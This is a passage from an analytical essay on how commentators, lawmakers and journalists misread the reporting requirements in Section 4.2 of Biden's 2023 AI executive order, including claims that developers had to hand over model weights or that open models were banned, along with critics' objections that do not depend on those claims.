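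Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, came closer to making the claim than any other elected official. On 21 March 2024 she chaired a House hearing on the order, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She said the order made companies "regularly hand over highly sensitive proprietary data, like testing results" to the Commerce Department, and later said they had to share "the crown jewel secrets of the most powerful AI systems on earth" every day. *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, an account of the hearing from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, repeated that line.

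A listener could easily have thought Mace meant model weights, since they are an AI company's crown jewels. But she did not mention weights in either statement, and her one example was test results. "Daily" was also an exaggeration, since the Commerce Department later proposed quarterly reports. In her opening remarks, Mace had described the duty more accurately, as sharing "critical data about their most valuable assets".

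Nine days before the hearing, two staff members of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns for smaller government, had written to another House subcommittee. Their letter, *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024), said that developers would have to submit "safety test results, development plans, details of model weights, and more". The mention of weights is defensible, because who holds the weights is a detail about them, but it is vague enough that a reader could think it meant the numbers themselves. Combining Mace's "hand over" with this letter's "model weights" would produce the false claim, though there is no evidence that anyone did so.

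Neil Chilson, who testified at Mace's hearing that the order was unlawful, had good reason to point out a seizure of models if he had found one in the text. When Representative Tim Burchett asked what materials or goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information." In his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), he lists "ownership and possession of certain AI models" among the subjects companies would have to provide information about, and predicts "reams of filings".

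Jennifer Huddleston wrongly said at the same hearing that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming". She confused reporting test results to the government with giving it access to run the tests, which companies ran themselves.

Some journalists made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they compared Trump's new order with Biden's. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) said that voluntary government review of unreleased models "closely mirrors the Biden-era mandatory requirement". Biden's order required companies to report information, and his officials tested models only under voluntary agreements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* called government review before release a "Biden-era idea", which is fair because those agreements date from his presidency. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S.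 Early Access* came closer to the text with "mandatory information-sharing agreements", although the reporting requirement was not an agreement. Someone who reads that Biden made companies submit their models for review could easily conclude that the companies handed over the weights.

### The claim that the order banned open models

The best-documented misreading of clause (B) is a different claim, about open-source models. Within days of the signing, Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, wrote that the order was "essentially banning" fully open-source models with more than 10 billion parameters. She cited as evidence the reporting requirements and the clause's reference to measures protecting model weights. She seems to have reasoned that a developer who must protect the weights cannot publish them.

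Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that Reddy was wrong, because the developer of an open model could comply with the clause by emailing the government that it had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. He granted that this might look bad, but said that was what being open source meant. He also corrected her figure, noting that "tens of billions" of parameters means at least 20 billion. Mowshowitz opposed open models and said he would favor a ban if the order eventually led to one. His reading is more credible because he would have welcomed the ban Reddy described.

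Reddy also overlooked the computing threshold. By the six-operations rule, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after training on

10^26 / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^15 tokens,

which is more than 5,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Reddy's claim and the surrender claim both mistake a duty to describe something for a duty to do it. Reddy thought developers had to keep their weights locked up, which would hurt those who wanted to publish them, while under the surrender claim developers had to send out a copy, which would hurt those who wanted to keep them private. One person misread the computing threshold in the same way, complaining that the government had limited how much math Americans were allowed to do, although a company could exceed the threshold as long as it reported.

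Reddy's reading was still circulating in December 2023, when it appeared in The Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from a security research organization. The briefing correctly states that developers had to report how they secured their weights, but its next paragraph describes a provision that requires them to protect the weights, "effectively restricting developers from open-sourcing their code". It links this complaint to an open letter to Biden from a group that included the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen.

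Other readers understood the clause from the start. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, posted the text of Section 4.2 soon after its publication and summarized it as a duty to report plans, who owns the weights, and how they are secured. Nesov thought this might give people inside a company an argument against publishing the weights of a very powerful model. He therefore expected some of the pressure on open models that worried Reddy, but through its influence on executives rather than through a ban.

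Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, three researchers sympathetic to open models, also saw no ban on publishing weights in the order. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they called it "good news on paper", partly because it contained no licensing requirement, but warned that much depended on how agencies carried it out.

### Likely sources of the error

Nobody has explained in public how they came to believe the surrender claim, so its causes are a matter of inference.

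The White House fact sheet is one likely source of the misreading. It came out before the full text of the order, and some people reacted to it without having seen the order. According to the fact sheet, developers of the most powerful systems would have to share their safety test results and "other critical information" with the government. Fortune (2023) reported this the same day as "safety test results and other information". Readers who knew how valuable weights are might have guessed that the other information included them. Lawyers' summaries could also be vague. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) mentioned "other obligations regarding federal data and model weights" in its overview of the safety rules, which leaves open whether companies had to guard the weights, describe them or deliver them.

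People who did look at the order may have misread the word "possession". Section 4.2 requires companies to "provide the Federal Government" with information, and a few lines later it refers to "the ownership and possession of the model weights". A hurried reader could connect the two phrases and conclude that the government was to possess the weights, but the clause requires companies to report which companies or people already possess them.

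Biden's use of the Defense Production Act probably made the claim easier to believe. People associate the law with war and with presidents giving orders to factories, so they may expect a president who invokes it to take something. Press coverage, even when accurate, reinforced the impression of force. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) was about test results, and GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* was about companies' duty to tell the government when they start building a powerful model. In Congress, the Republican committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers complained that Biden used the Act on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) described the dispute as being about making developers "share information with the government".

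Section 4.6 of the order may also have added to the confusion. It called for a public consultation and a report on published weights but imposed no duties on companies. The consultation opened in February 2024, and NTIA (2024) received more than 300 comments. One came from a coalition defending open models, according to Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024). At Mace's hearing, even Chilson, a careful reader of Section 4.2, called the consultation a "rulemaking", a term that implies binding rules were on the way.

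In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems". The Associated Press reported the news in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024), with the qualification that this held for now. The qualification was fair, since NTIA proposed that officials collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it when appropriate, and acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

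By then, people had been hearing about Biden, the Commerce Department and model weights for nine months. The restrictions under discussion would have kept developers from publishing weights, without giving the government a copy. But someone who followed the debate loosely might have remembered only that the government wanted the weights.

### Objections that do not need the false claim

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought it was a mistake to base reporting requirements on computing power. Computers keep getting more powerful, he wrote, so small companies without compliance departments would eventually cross a threshold meant for large ones. He also expected the reports to become more burdensome over time. He wanted the government to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying models, though he conceded that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source.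 Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. He said someone could mount a gun on a robot dog and guide it with an image-recognition model of under 100 million parameters, which a computing threshold would miss.

Mowshowitz replied that rules on applications come too late for a powerful open model, because anyone can alter it and use it for anything. To enforce such rules, the government would have to monitor what everyone does with their models, which is far more intrusive than tracking a few enormous training runs. If a future model above the threshold were harmless, its developer could say so in a few lines. He added that better algorithms would keep making models more capable for the same computing power, so raising the threshold might not be safe. His reply answers Ng better than it answers Fan, whose robot dog would fall below any threshold for large models. But most of the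 order's later sections dealt with particular uses of AI, so Biden had not chosen to address models instead of applications.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried more about what would follow the order. He warned of "death by a thousand cuts", in which agencies gradually turn voluntary guidelines into back-door regulation. At Mace's hearing he said that the order let hundreds of federal bodies look at AI without clear permission from Congress. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2024) repeated his earlier description of the order as "unilateral and heavy-handed".

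Mowshowitz considered this kind of slippery-slope argument usually valid, and the right reason to worry about the order. But he complained that the order's critics offered no alternative except doing nothing, and that some objected even to the government writing reports. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness at the hearing, called the order "preparation" rather than overreach, and said that common baselines would give companies more certainty. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat present, added that Congress had not passed any of its AI bills and had left the president to fill the gap. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed that September partly supports Thierer, since it allowed questions on topics beyond those in the order.

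Mace raised a security concern that nobody at the hearing fully answered. She cited Brookings fellow John Villasenor, who had warned that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list" of American AI computing sites. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. When Mace asked whether the department could keep such data from China, Turner Lee said yes but did not explain why. The concern is reasonable even though the reports contained no weights, because knowing where a computing cluster is could help an attacker.

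The reporting requirement could also change how companies behave. Chilson told the hearing that some companies might keep their models below the threshold to avoid reporting. Mowshowitz worried that companies might run fewer safety tests if they had to report the results, though he thought a company with no tests to report would stand out.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, suspected that the largest AI companies had shaped the order to keep out competitors. Sinofsky (2023), in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, compared the computing thresholds to a rule that might have capped early spreadsheets at 255 rows because chips then couldn't handle more. He admitted that he did not know where the numbers came from, and his theory that the big companies had supplied them was a guess. The theory fits Section 4.2 poorly, since a high threshold put the paperwork on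 the largest developers and spared the small ones. His argument fits the order as a whole better, because the order gave 29 senior officials a part in AI policy and a startup doesn't have the resources to deal with that many departments.
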